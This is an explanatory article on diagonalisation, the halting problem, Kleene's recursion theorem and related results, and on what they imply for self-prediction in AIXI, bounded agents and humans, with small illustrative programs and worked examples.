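# Diagonalisation, the halting problem and the limits of self-modelling in AIXI, bounded agents and humans

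## What are self-modelling, diagonalisation and the halting problem?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses acts, such as a chess program, a robot or a person. To choose well, it needs a model of its world. If the agent is part of that world, the model must also cover the agent, and the part that does so is called its self-model. Diagonalisation is a method of proof from mathematical logic, often used to show that no list or procedure of a certain kind can be complete. Its best-known result in computer science is that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. This result bears on self-models because an agent that runs as a program has to forecast a program's behaviour when it forecasts its own.

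Suppose a program that plans deliveries for a warehouse starts searching for a good set of routes at nine o'clock. If it will still be searching at ten, the drivers will leave late, so it should book an extra van now. Its model of the morning therefore has to include how long its own search will take. The program's forecast of traffic doesn't change the traffic, but its forecast of its own search can change the search. If it predicts that it will run late, it may accept rougher routes and finish at half past nine, which makes the forecast false.

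Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same kind of parts, and her choice is one of the facts about it. Agents in Emmy's position, such as the delivery planner, are usually called embedded agents.

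### Describing, simulating and predicting oneself

Three different abilities go under the name of self-knowledge, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

- **Self-description** is having a complete and correct account of one's own workings. For the planner this is its source code, which may well sit in a file on the same disk.
- **Self-simulation** is running that account step by step, as one would run any other program.
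- **Self-prediction** is having a forecast of one's own act before performing it. The planner needs a right answer at five past nine to the question of whether it will still be searching at ten.

None of these guarantees the others. The planner could load its own code and run it in a separate window, but a step-by-step simulation on the same computer ordinarily takes at least as long as the original, so a prediction about ten o'clock would arrive after ten. Prediction is also possible without the other two. If the planner has a log of its last 500 searches and all of them took under forty minutes, it can make a decent forecast of how long the next one will take without looking at its code.

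### Programs, computability and oracles

The standard definition of a program comes from Turing's *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). His machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. Its current condition and the scanned symbol determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, or enters a new condition. A program is a table of such rules. Turing argued that these moves are enough for any calculation that follows fixed rules. He based his argument on a human clerk with pencil and paper, who has a limited number of "states of mind" and can take in only so many symbols at a glance.

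Turing then encoded every table of rules as a whole number. The machine that prints 010101... forever has four rules, and its number has 47 digits, beginning 3133253117. The later proofs depend on this coding because a number can be written on a tape, which lets one program be the input of another. Turing used it to design a universal machine, which takes the description of any machine and prints what that machine would print. Every computer that loads software works on this principle.

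A question is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer to it. For questions that are not computable, logicians imagine an oracle, a device that supplies the answers. A halting oracle, for instance, would correctly report whether any ordinary program halts. Nobody can build one, but oracles are useful for comparing how hard problems are. As Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, programs with access to an oracle still have a halting problem of their own, which no program of that same kind can solve. The reflective oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) are an attempt to avoid this. They answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, and may answer at random in borderline cases.

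### The diagonal pattern

Suppose someone has a list of programs, each of which prints an endless row of 0s and 1s. The table shows the first four digits of the first four rows.

| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Program 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Program 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Diagonal, flipped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

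The bold digits on the diagonal read 0110. Swapping every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 gives 1001. This new row differs from program 1's row at the first digit, from program 2's at the second, and so on, so it cannot be on the list, however long the list is. Georg Cantor used this argument to show that no list contains every endless sequence of 0s and 1s.

A list of all the programs that print endless rows of digits exists, because programs correspond to whole numbers. The flipped diagonal differs from every row these programs print, so no program can print it. Turing noticed that it nevertheless looks computable, and he explained why it is not. Computing it would require first separating the programs that print digits for ever from those that eventually stop printing, and no program can do that.

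He worried that the flipping version of the proof would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave another without flipping. Suppose a sorting program did exist. We could then build a machine H that sorts every number in turn and, for the nth good program, works out its nth digit and copies it down. By assumption, each test and each copying job ends, so H prints for ever and must appear on its own list, say in place 50. When H gets there, it has to work out its own first 50 digits. It can work out the first 49, but to find the 50th digit of H it must first find the 50th digit of H, so it gets stuck. H therefore does not print for ever, which contradicts the sorting program's classification of it as good.

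This older proof deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of self-knowledge. H fails because it needs its own output before it can produce that output, not because it does the opposite of anything.

### The halting proof, line by line

The proof in modern textbooks is shorter. Assume that somebody has written a checker, HALTS(p, x), which always finishes and correctly returns "yes" if program p stops on input x and "no" if it runs for ever. With the checker in hand, anyone could write this:

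```
1   program OPPOSITE(p):
2       if HALTS(p, p) = "yes":
3           loop forever
4       else:
5           stop
```

Line 1 reads the text of a program p. Line 2 calls the checker to find out whether p would stop if given its own text as input. Running a program on its own text is unusual, but it causes no problem; a word counter, for example, can count the words in its own source file. If the checker returns "yes", line 3 sends OPPOSITE into an endless loop. If it returns "no", line 5 stops OPPOSITE immediately.

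When OPPOSITE runs on its own text, the checker must return "yes" or "no", because by assumption it always finishes. If it returns "yes", meaning that this run will stop, line 3 makes the run go on forever. If it returns "no", line 5 stops the run. Either answer is false. Everything in OPPOSITE except the checker is easy to program, so the checker cannot exist.

This argument uses a table too. Each row is a program, each column is the text of a program, and an entry is 1 if the row's program stops on the column's text and 0 if it does not. OPPOSITE stops on exactly those texts whose programs do not stop on themselves, so its row would be the diagonal with its 0s and 1s swapped, which is never one of the rows.

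Books usually credit this proof to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the proof nor the word "halt" in his 1936 paper, since Turing meant his machines to run for ever. He proved that no machine can decide whether any given machine will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu think he deserves qualified credit because this result converts easily into the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave a version of the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in his 1958 book. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, partly supports an earlier claim that Davis was also the first to state the problem, though Kleene's passage seems to show that Kleene stated it first.

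The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program. It does not identify a particular program whose behaviour must remain unknown. For any single program, either a checker that always returns "yes" or one that always returns "no" is right. Many cases are also easy in practice. If a program stops, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it stop, and if it enters an exact repeating loop, an observer can detect the repetition. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that prints another digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes (prime numbers two apart, such as 11 and 13). Whether it will ever stop printing new digits is an open question in number theory.

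For all the theorem shows, then, the delivery planner could be right about itself every morning of the year.

### Programs that contain their own source code

A tempting explanation of why self-knowledge runs into trouble is lack of room. If a program held a complete copy of itself, the copy would have to hold a copy, and so on without end. The explanation is wrong. A line of Python from the study notes *Kleene’s Recursion Theorem* is enough to refute it:

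```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

When run, this program prints its own source code exactly. Programmers call such a program a quine. The first half stores a piece of text under the name s, with a gap marked %r. The second half prints that text with the gap filled by a quoted copy of the same text (the doubled percent sign comes out single). There is no infinite regress because the stored text leaves out its own quotation, which the printing step puts back. *The Recursion Theorem* (Minea, 2019) gives the general recipe as a stored description of part of the program plus code that prints both the description and the rest of the program.

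Printing is only one use of the trick. Kleene had published the general theorem in 1938. In the form given by Moschovakis, in *Kleene’s amazing second recursion theorem*, and simplified a little, it runs as follows. Let f be any task that a program can carry out on two inputs, the text of a program and some further data x. Then there is a program e such that, for every x,

e(x) = f(e, x).

The program e carries out the task f with its own complete text as the first input. If f is "count the characters in the program text", e prints its own length. If f is "check whether x equals the program text", e recognises its own text among those of other programs, an application given in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton in the same way, from the task "build the machine that this text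 describes".

The construction takes only a few steps:

1. For any program p, write D(p) for the text of p with p's own text built in as its first input. Producing D(p) from p is a mechanical editing job.
2. Write a program B that takes a text p and data x, works out D(p), and then carries out f on D(p) and x.
3. Let b be the text of B, and let e be D(b), that is, B with its own text built in.
4. Running e on x means running B on b and x. By step 2, B works out D(b), which is e, and carries out f on e and x.

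Step 3 gives a program its own text, just as line 2 of the halting proof does. Kleene's theorem uses the diagonal construction without the reversal, so it yields a working program instead of a contradiction.

The programming language needs no special feature for this, as an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture stresses. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains that, in practice, one may write a program as if its full text were already given. If the language also has an interpreter, the program can run that text and so simulate itself. Demski and Garrabrant use the same technique to write a small agent and a small universe whose source codes refer to each other, so even an embedded agent can have an exact description of itself and its surroundings, at least in a toy world.

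So a program can have a complete description of itself, and that description can be short, but having it isn't enough for the program to predict its own output. Suppose a program obtains its own text and runs it from the beginning to learn what it will eventually print. As with Turing's H, the simulated copy reaches the same instruction and starts another copy, and none of them ever prints anything.

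Self-description makes the halting proof easier. In a letter to *The Computer Journal*, Strachey (1965) needed only a routine P that calls the checker on P itself, loops if the answer is that P terminates, and returns otherwise. The checker then has, in his words, "exactly the wrong value". Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can refer to itself in this way. Full access to its own code therefore helps produce the contradiction rather than preventing it. The obstacle to self-prediction must lie in getting from the code to an answer before the program acts.

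Three questions follow. The first is whether every self-model must therefore be wrong or incomplete, and if so, whether the cause is logic or only limited memory and time. The second concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable world but is not itself computable, so it leaves itself out, and the question is whether this ruins it as a theory of agents. The third is whether human learners are under the same limit. Turing modelled his machine on a person doing sums, but following written rules is only a small part of what people do, so the resemblance alone does not settle the question.

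## Why can no agent always predict its own next act?

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right. It has a forecasting routine, PREDICT, which takes the source code of any agent at such a fork and returns "left" or "right". The agent below runs PREDICT on its own code and then goes the opposite way from the forecast.

```
1   program CONTRARY:
2       me = the text of this program
3       forecast = PREDICT(me)
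4       if forecast = "left":
5           go right
6       else:
7           go left
```

Line 2 is allowed because Kleene's theorem lets any program obtain its own text. Line 3 passes that text to the routine and waits for a result. If the routine returns "left", line 5 sends the agent right, and if it returns "right", line 7 sends the agent left, so the forecast is false either way. The routine might also run forever, in which case the agent never gets past line 3 and there is no forecast.

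Real agents usually have a deadline. Suppose this agent must move by noon, and goes left if PREDICT has not finished by then. "Left" would then be the right answer, but PREDICT did not return it in time. So for this agent, PREDICT returns a wrong answer, returns one too late or never returns one, and any other routine put in its place would also fail in one of these ways.

Every predictor therefore fails on some agent, so no method of self-prediction is right for every agent that might use it. As with the halting theorem, this does not imply that there is a single agent on which every predictor fails.

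### What the proof assumes

The proof works only if PREDICT is computable and the agent can both consult it before acting and act against its forecast. If any one of these conditions fails, a perfect predictor is possible.

The proof applies to any predictor that the agents it predicts can use, whether or not it is computable. A computable predictor is always available to them, since any program can include a copy of any other. A halting oracle, however, could predict every ordinary program, including CONTRARY, by determining whether the program ever reaches the instruction to go left. Ordinary programs cannot call the oracle, so they cannot look up its prediction and do the opposite. But if the agents can call the oracle too, one of them can do so at line 3, and the oracle fails just as PREDICT did.

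The second assumption fails when an observer keeps the forecast private. An engineer can run a copy of CONTRARY on a faster machine and write down the result before the original acts. The forecast will be right, and the agent can't make it wrong, because the forecast doesn't enter its calculation. But if the agent knows how the engineer made the forecast and has time to repeat the work on its own code, it can work out the forecast without seeing it. So the engineer needs an advantage beyond secrecy, such as a faster machine or a fact that the agent lacks.

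The third assumption is about how acts depend on forecasts. The delivery planner also reacts to its own forecast, but less strongly than CONTRARY does. Suppose that when it expects its search to last F minutes, it cuts corners so that the search lasts 90 − F/2 minutes. A forecast of 80 minutes then produces a search of 50, and a forecast of 40 produces a search of 70, so both forecasts are false. But a forecast of 60 produces a search of 60, so the planner can adopt that forecast, react to it and still be right. The value 60 is called a fixed point of the reaction because the reaction leaves it unchanged. CONTRARY's reaction has no fixed point, since "left" leads to right and "right" leads to left.

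So a forecast can be right even when it influences the thing forecast. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) makes this point against an older philosophical claim that no forecast can allow for the effect of the agent's learning it. Adaptive control theory, the engineering of machines that adjust themselves as they run, refutes that claim.

### How much failure the proof guarantees

Adding a comment line to CONTRARY gives a program with a different text, and PREDICT fails on that one as well. We can add any number of different comments, so every predictor fails on infinitely many programs. This tells us very little about how often a predictor fails in use, because it could be wrong about all of these programs and right about every program that anyone has ever had a reason to run. If an agent's code contains no instruction for going left, for example, a checker can establish that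 the agent will not go left just by reading the code.

A programmer also can't remove these failures by patching PREDICT. Someone who discovers that CONTRARY goes left could add an exception so that PREDICT returns "left" for that text. The new version is then right about CONTRARY, which still contains the old version, but it fails on a contrarian built from the new version. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, makes the same point about diagonal tables, where adding a row doesn't help because it also adds a new diagonal entry.

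Allowing PREDICT to return more forecasts doesn't help either if each one names a definite act. If it returns "stays put", for example, the agent can go left and make the forecast false. No act can make the answer "unknown" false, so a predictor that may return it can be right every time it names an act, as long as it returns "unknown" for its own contrarians. The most useful consequence for an engineer is probably that a self-predictor can't guarantee both that it will give a forecast and that the forecast will be right, but the engineer can choose which guarantee to keep.

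### Agents that do not set out to refute themselves

CONTRARY is an odd agent, so the proof may not matter to an agent that never defies its forecasts. Such an agent is easy to build. It chooses an act, such as going left, records that act as its forecast, and then does it, so its forecasts are always true. People do something similar when they make a plan and stick to it.

An agent has difficulty predicting its own next act when it gains by proving the prediction wrong. Suppose a bookmaker reads the agent's forecast of whether it will go left or right, then pays it 100 dollars for doing the opposite and nothing for doing what it forecast. If the agent correctly forecasts "left", it gets nothing, although going right would have paid 100 dollars. The same problem arises if it correctly forecasts "right". In this game, no agent can both forecast its act correctly and choose the act that pays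 best.

Unlimited computing power would not get round this argument, because it does not rely on any facts about programs. An agent that always does what it forecasts stays accurate but loses 100 dollars a round. An agent that only wants money and understands the terms behaves exactly like CONTRARY, although nobody designed it to. The same problem can arise without a bookmaker. If a goalkeeper finds out where a striker expects to shoot, the striker has a good reason to shoot somewhere else.

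Knowing one's own act in advance can also cause trouble where nobody rewards defiance. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. A common way to value an act A is to work out how probable each outcome B is, given that one does A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is already certain that it will take the ten, it assigns zero probability to taking the five. The formula for the value of taking the five then divides zero by zero, so the agent can't compare the two options. An agent that decides this way must stay at least slightly unsure of its choice until it has made it.

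### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere showed that Cantor's proof, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and several classical paradoxes all have the same form. He used category theory, an abstract language for comparing mathematical structures. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates the result with ordinary sets and functions.

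Take a table whose rows and columns have the same labels, and write E(a, x) for the entry in row a and column x. Suppose the table is complete, meaning that every way of assigning one entry to each column appears as a row. Then every rule g that replaces entries with entries leaves at least one entry unchanged.

The proof is short. Apply g to each entry on the diagonal, which gives the assignment

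h(x) = g(E(x, x)).

Because the table is complete, h is one of its rows, say row a. The entry of that row in column a is E(a, a), which equals g(E(a, a)) by the definition of h. So g leaves this entry unchanged.

For self-prediction, the theorem's contrapositive is more useful. If some rule changes every entry, the table can't be complete. Let the labels be program texts, and let E(a, x) be the forecast of whether program a goes left or right when it receives text x. Swapping left and right changes every entry, so at least one assignment of acts to texts is missing from the table. A program that receives x, looks up E(x, x) and goes the other way carries out such a missing assignment, so the table is wrong about that program. Only this last step requires the table to be computable, because the program has to look up entries in it.

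The theorem also shows that CONTRARY must have more than one possible act, but need not have exactly two. One of Yanofsky's examples uses the ten digits and replaces each digit d with 9 − d, which changes all of them. Higuchi proves that, for ordinary sets, a complete table exists only if its entries can take just one value. An agent with only one possible act is perfectly predictable, but that case is trivial.

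Yanofsky also observes that the altered entries need not lie on the diagonal, as long as every row contains one, and asks whether self-reference plays a part in these proofs. An example with two agents suggests that prediction can fail even if no agent consults a forecast about itself. Suppose Ann's robot does whatever PREDICT returns for Bob's robot, and Bob's robot does the opposite of whatever PREDICT returns for Ann's. If both forecasts were right, Ann's robot would do the same as Bob's, and Bob's would do the opposite of Ann's. At least one forecast must therefore be wrong, so PREDICT would still fail if agents were forbidden to run it on their own code.

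### Rice's theorem

CONTRARY defeats forecasts of a single act. Rice's theorem covers general questions about a program's behaviour, such as whether any orders could ever make the delivery planner book more than ten vans. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes. Properties of its text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, are often easy to check.

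Yanofsky derives this from Kleene's theorem with a proof that generalises CONTRARY. Suppose a program CHECK decides the property, and let *a* be a program that has the property and *b* a program that lacks it. A third program can obtain its own text, run CHECK on it, and then behave like *b* if the verdict is "yes" and like *a* if the verdict is "no". CHECK is therefore wrong about this program whichever verdict it gives.

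An agent therefore cannot have a general test for whether code, its own or a proposed replacement, would ever behave in some unwanted way, but it can have tests that work in many cases. For example, if the planner's booking instruction is inside a loop that stops at ten, a reader of the code can see that the planner will never book an eleventh van. Since the theorem rules out a checker that works on all code, programmers have a reason to write agents whose code is easy to check.

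### Observers inside the world they predict

Rice's theorem and the proof about CONTRARY concern computable procedures. Karl Popper, Thomas Breuer and David Wolpert asked instead what information a physical device can obtain about a world that contains it.

Popper's "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950) argues that a calculator inside the universe cannot predict all of its own future states. Popper was arguing against Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intellect that knows the present state of the universe and calculates its whole future. Popper's calculator would need a complete and current record of its own state, but making the record changes that state, so the record is always out of date. Kleene's theorem doesn't answer this argument, because it concerns a program's text, which stays fixed while the program's state changes.

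Popper's argument does not depend on quantum randomness and would hold even in an entirely Newtonian world, as the London Review of Books' review of *The Open Universe*, his later book on the subject, explains. He claimed only to have shown that science does not imply determinism, not to have refuted it as a philosophical doctrine. Although he wrote about calculating machines, the lag in the record would affect any device that takes time to examine itself, even one whose work no ordinary program could do. The argument's weakness is its looseness. Wolpert calls this earlier work quite informal and dismisses the book's notion of "structurally identical predictors" as formally meaningless.

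Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result concerns the present rather than the future, and it holds for classical and quantum systems, both deterministic and random. For example, suppose a room contains five on-off switches, and three of them make up the observer's entire memory. The room has 32 possible states and the memory has eight, so some different states of the room must leave the memory exactly the same.

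An observer that cannot determine the present state of the whole room has no exact starting point for predicting the room's future, however fast or powerful its reasoning. It may still predict its own next act if that act depends only on switches it can read. The limit therefore differs in kind from the one in the CONTRARY example, and it arises even though nothing here defies a forecast.

Wolpert's result is closer to CONTRARY and is the most general of the three. His "inference device" can be a computer making a prediction, a scientist with a measuring instrument, or a memory. He describes it by two functions on the set of all possible histories of the universe. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in a given history, and the conclusion function Y gives its yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, there is a setup that guarantees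 a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value.

Now let the quantity be the device's own answer, and ask the device "Will your answer be no?" Both yes and no would be wrong. So every device has at least one yes-or-no quantity that it cannot infer. This limit remains even if the device has more time, may answer after the event, or has the correct answer typed into it beforehand. The proof assumes nothing about how the device works, so it would cover a halting oracle, if our universe could contain one.

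A question about the device's own answer is, in a sense, a trick. Wolpert also proves that, for any single quantity, some device can infer it. His theorem rules out a device that can correctly answer every question about the universe, so it gives no reason to distrust a device that forecasts rain. His devices always give an answer, so they can fail only by answering wrongly. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds devices that may reach no conclusion for some setups, as a program may fail to halt for some inputs.

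### Does a bigger agent always out-predict a smaller one?

An exchange on the forum LessWrong tested the idea that a bigger agent can predict a smaller one but never the reverse. *Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025), an essay about conflicts with more capable opponents, calls an agent "strictly more competent" than another if it can predict, with little computation, everything the other will do. The stronger agent can then work out how the weaker one would react to each possible move and choose the move that best exploits it. The essay calls this diagonalising against the weaker agent. Its first version claimed that the weaker agent could not predict the stronger one in return, because mutual prediction would lead to an infinite regress and contradict the halting theorem.

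A reader commenting on *Diagonalization* objected that the contradiction arises only if one agent acts against the other's prediction. Agents can reason about each other without simulating each other from the start, so they can avoid a regress, and there is probably no useful way to rank agents by size. The objection is correct. For example, two drivers who always keep to the left can predict each other perfectly, however clever they are.

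habryka accepted the point and rewrote the proof. The revised text of *Diagonalization* restricts the claim to adversarial games and uses rock, paper, scissors as its example. Suppose player A foresees that B will choose rock, and so chooses paper. If B foresees this too, B chooses scissors, and A's prediction was wrong after all. The two players cannot both predict perfectly and both exploit their predictions. In some games there is a stable pair of choices, from which neither player gains by departing alone (a Nash equilibrium), and there two perfect predictors can settle on that pair. Rock, paper, scissors has no such pair unless the players choose at random.

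Wolpert had already proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If the first device can infer the second, some setup of the first guarantees that its answer is the same as the second's. If the second can infer the first, it must be able to answer correctly whether the first will answer no, so some setup of the second guarantees that its answer is the opposite of the first's. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur together, and the two answers would then have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

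This proof does not depend on the size of the devices, and the theorem does not establish which of the two fails. An agent's access to information can matter far more than its size. If a predictor with a million lines of code displays its forecast on a screen, an agent with five lines can read it and do the opposite.

A bigger agent may even profit from letting a smaller one predict it. The reader who objected to the essay gave a variant of Newcomb's problem as an example. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in one of two boxes only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave the other. In the variant, the predictor is the weaker reasoner, and the agent can work out everything the predictor will do. But the box may stay empty if the agent's reasoning becomes too intricate for the predictor to follow, so the agent has to keep its reasoning simple to get the money.

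## Does the limit hold for agents with finite memory and time?

The halting theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory and time. Robots and brains have neither, and the halting problem can be solved for machines with a fixed amount of memory. This seems to be a serious objection to drawing lessons about real agents from the theorem.

Suppose a machine has n bits of memory, including its program, its data and its current place in the program, and receives no input while running. It has at most 2^n possible states, and each state determines the next. A three-bit machine, for example, has at most eight states. If it is still running after eight steps, it has been through nine states, counting the one it started in, so at least one state has repeated and the machine will loop forever. A checker can therefore decide whether any n-bit machine halts by running it for up to 2^n steps and answering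 "yes" if it stops and "no" if it doesn't. The checker needs n bits for a copy of the machine, n + 1 bits for a step counter and a small fixed amount for its own instructions. An observer who can watch the original machine needs only the counter.

This can take too long to be practical. A machine with 100 bits of memory has about 1.3 × 10^30 states. A checker that went through a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years in the worst case.

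The checker also has to be outside the machine it checks. Suppose a checker needed only 900 bits of memory, including the text it was examining, and gave the right answer for every machine of up to 1,000 bits. The program OPPOSITE from the halting proof adds only a few instructions to the checker, so it would also fit into 1,000 bits, and the checker would give the wrong answer for it. The diagonal argument therefore still applies when memory is finite, and it shows that a checker that gives the right answer for every machine of a given size needs roughly as much memory as those machines, or more.

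### Hibbard's finite agents

Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes to build finiteness into the definition of an agent. Current physics puts the information capacity of the universe at no more than 10^120 bits, or 10^90 if one leaves out gravity, so he sees no need for endless tapes or for the axioms of whole-number arithmetic. His agents and their environments are finite stochastic programs, which have limited memory and may toss coins. They interact for a limited number of steps, with a finite set of possible acts and a finite set of possible observations. After a history h, the agent adopts as its model of the environment the program q with the highest value of

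P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|),

where |q| is the length of q in bits. The first factor favours programs that fit the history, and the second favours short ones.

An agent can compute this model in finite time, but the resources needed grow exponentially with the length of the history, so in practice it has to approximate. More computing power would improve its approximations, which gives it a reason to acquire more. To judge how much the extra power is worth, however, it would have to work out what it would compute with that power. It could do so only slowly, and the world would keep changing in the meantime.

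Hibbard's answer is an agent that learns to estimate the value of its acts from patterns in its own history. For each past act, the agent adds up the utility that followed, giving less weight to later utility. It adds this total to its history as another observation, then looks for the program that best predicts the enlarged history. A good program will include some way of computing the totals, and so will model part of what the agent does. The agent then predicts the total for each act now available and chooses the act with the highest prediction. Because it never simulates its future self, it needs no assumption about the form that self will take. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength rises fairly regularly with search depth, so a programmer can estimate the strength of an improved version before building it.

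Hibbard's proposal removes undecidability in the strict sense, because a theory of agents and environments can be consistent, complete and decidable if everything is finite. But checking a world of 10^120 bits by running through its states could take 2^(10^120) steps, and no machine inside that world could store a full copy of it. Hibbard also does not prove or test how good his agent's forecasts of its own value would be. He concedes that inaccurate models, limited memory and the need to reason in real time are more serious problems for actual agents than the logical ones his proposal removes.

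### Forecasts with a deadline

CONTRARY, the agent that reverses its own forecast, still defeated PREDICT when it had to move by noon, but a deadline does limit how long it can take to find out what CONTRARY will do. Suppose CONTRARY has 1,000 steps in which to move, and goes left by default if it has no forecast by step 990. PREDICT can be right only by taking more than 990 steps, which is about as long as CONTRARY takes. Without a deadline, the answer might never come, but with one, anyone can get it by running CONTRARY for 1,000 steps.

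Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, turns this into a general result about "deciders", programs that answer yes or no to a problem. He allows each decider T steps, where T may grow with the size of the problem, and counts a failure to answer in that time as a no. He draws up a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem. Running a decider on a problem for T steps gives the entry, so every entry is computable. But if a single method could find every entry within T steps, a program could also produce the reversed diagonal within T steps. That program would be a decider, but it would differ from every row of the table, which is supposed to list all deciders. So any method that works for all deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider itself.

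Lloyd takes the technique from Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who used it in the 1960s to compare problems by the time they require. They also showed that a program can compute the reversed diagonal in time that grows no faster than T squared. The guaranteed delay can therefore be fairly modest, whereas no amount of time is enough to solve the halting problem.

Lloyd applies the result to a decider that answers questions about itself, and concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". He thinks this explains why people feel that their decisions are open until they have made them. Some of his statements go further than his proof. For instance, he writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did, but the proof covers only methods that have to work for every decider. His own essay contains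 a counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu at length, but she already knew that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

How often such shortcuts exist is an open question. Physicists predict the orbit of a gas planet from Kepler's laws without following its molecules, but Stephen Wolfram has argued that many systems, probably including people, can be predicted only by simulating them in full. He called this computational irreducibility. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, make the stronger conjecture that a universal machine can reproduce the outputs of most programs only by some form of step-by-step simulation, even with unlimited time. They could not settle the conjecture, and much of the difficulty was in defining "simulation" in a way that was neither trivial nor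 too strict. So the common belief that complicated agents have no shortcuts rests mostly on intuition and examples.

### Who has more time to calculate?

A deadline also matters when a person tries to escape prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person could be unpredictable in principle, whatever the predictor's abilities, by repeating the predictor's calculation and then doing something else. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven had tacitly assumed both parties could do enough calculation to finish, but the amount each needs depends on how much the other does.

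Suppose, for simplicity, that each party needs one step more than the other has. If the avoider has 1,000 steps and the predictor has 1,001, only the predictor finishes, and its prediction comes true. If the avoider has 1,002 steps instead, only the avoider finishes. They can't both finish, however many steps each has. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some avoider it can't predict, but they see no reason to believe in an avoider that no predictor can predict. They add that giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't save Scriven's argument, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and both might calculate forever.

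This is a good reply for outside predictors, but it is little help to an agent that predicts itself. Such an agent can't have more computing power than itself, and it doesn't need to repeat the calculation because it already has the forecast. If it would gain by defying the forecast, it needs only a few extra steps to do so.

### Dewey and Taylor on learned self-models

Most agents do not try to defy forecasts of their own behaviour, so a programmer might expect an ordinary learning agent to be able to learn a self-model from experience. Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, defended this view in a 2016 online post, *World-models containing self-models*. He accepted that uncomputable agents such as AIXI have a problem with self-models, though he thought that reflective oracles had largely solved it. He suggested that computable agents could learn about themselves in the same way as they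 learn about everything else.

He began with a case where a standard design goes wrong. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state of the world and an act. It plans by searching possible sequences of acts for the one with the highest predicted total reward. Suppose one act gives a high reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the episode, after which everything resets.

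In a made-up example of this effect, an episode has ten steps, and ordinary work earns a reward of 1 per step. At the first step only, the agent may instead press a button that gives a reward of 5 but forces it to do nothing for the other nine steps. Working throughout earns 10, and pressing the button earns 5. But the agent's search treats working as still possible after the button is pressed, so the agent expects 5 + 9 = 14. It presses the button in every episode, and more experience doesn't help. Its model correctly predicts the button's effect on the world and that doing nothing earns nothing. But the model can't represent the fact that the agent will do nothing, because it takes the agent's actions as inputs from the search.

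Dewey's fix is to learn a second model alongside the first:

- (state, act) → next state
- state → next state

The second model doesn't take an action as input, so it has to predict the agent's choices along with the rest of the world. To evaluate the button, the agent uses the first model for one step and the second for the remaining nine. Since every past press was followed by nine idle steps, the forecast falls to 5, and the agent goes back to work.

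Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, replied that this predicts the agent's effects without modelling the agent. Suppose someone edits the delivery planner's code on a Tuesday so that it books no vans on Sundays. A planner that could reason from its code to its behaviour would predict the problem that day, but one that had only learned how states follow one another would detect it on Sunday. Dewey answered that he did intend the agent to learn a world model that included a rough or exact model of itself, but granted that evaluating it would take a lot of computation.

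Taylor then estimated how much computation the agent needs. An agent that runs every hypothesis of up to l bits for up to t steps needs about 2^l × t steps in all, because there are about 2^l such hypotheses. A hypothesis that describes the agent has to produce some information about this whole computation within only t steps.

| l (bits) | t (steps for each hypothesis) | Steps for the whole agent | Agent's steps for each step of a hypothesis |
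|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | about 1 billion | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | about 1 trillion | about 1 million |
| 30 | 1,000 | about 1 trillion | about 1 billion |

With l = 20 and t = 1,000, a hypothesis that simulates the agent would run out of time after a millionth of the work. Raising t doesn't increase this fraction, because the agent then spends more time on every hypothesis, and raising l reduces it. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, has a budget of the same form.

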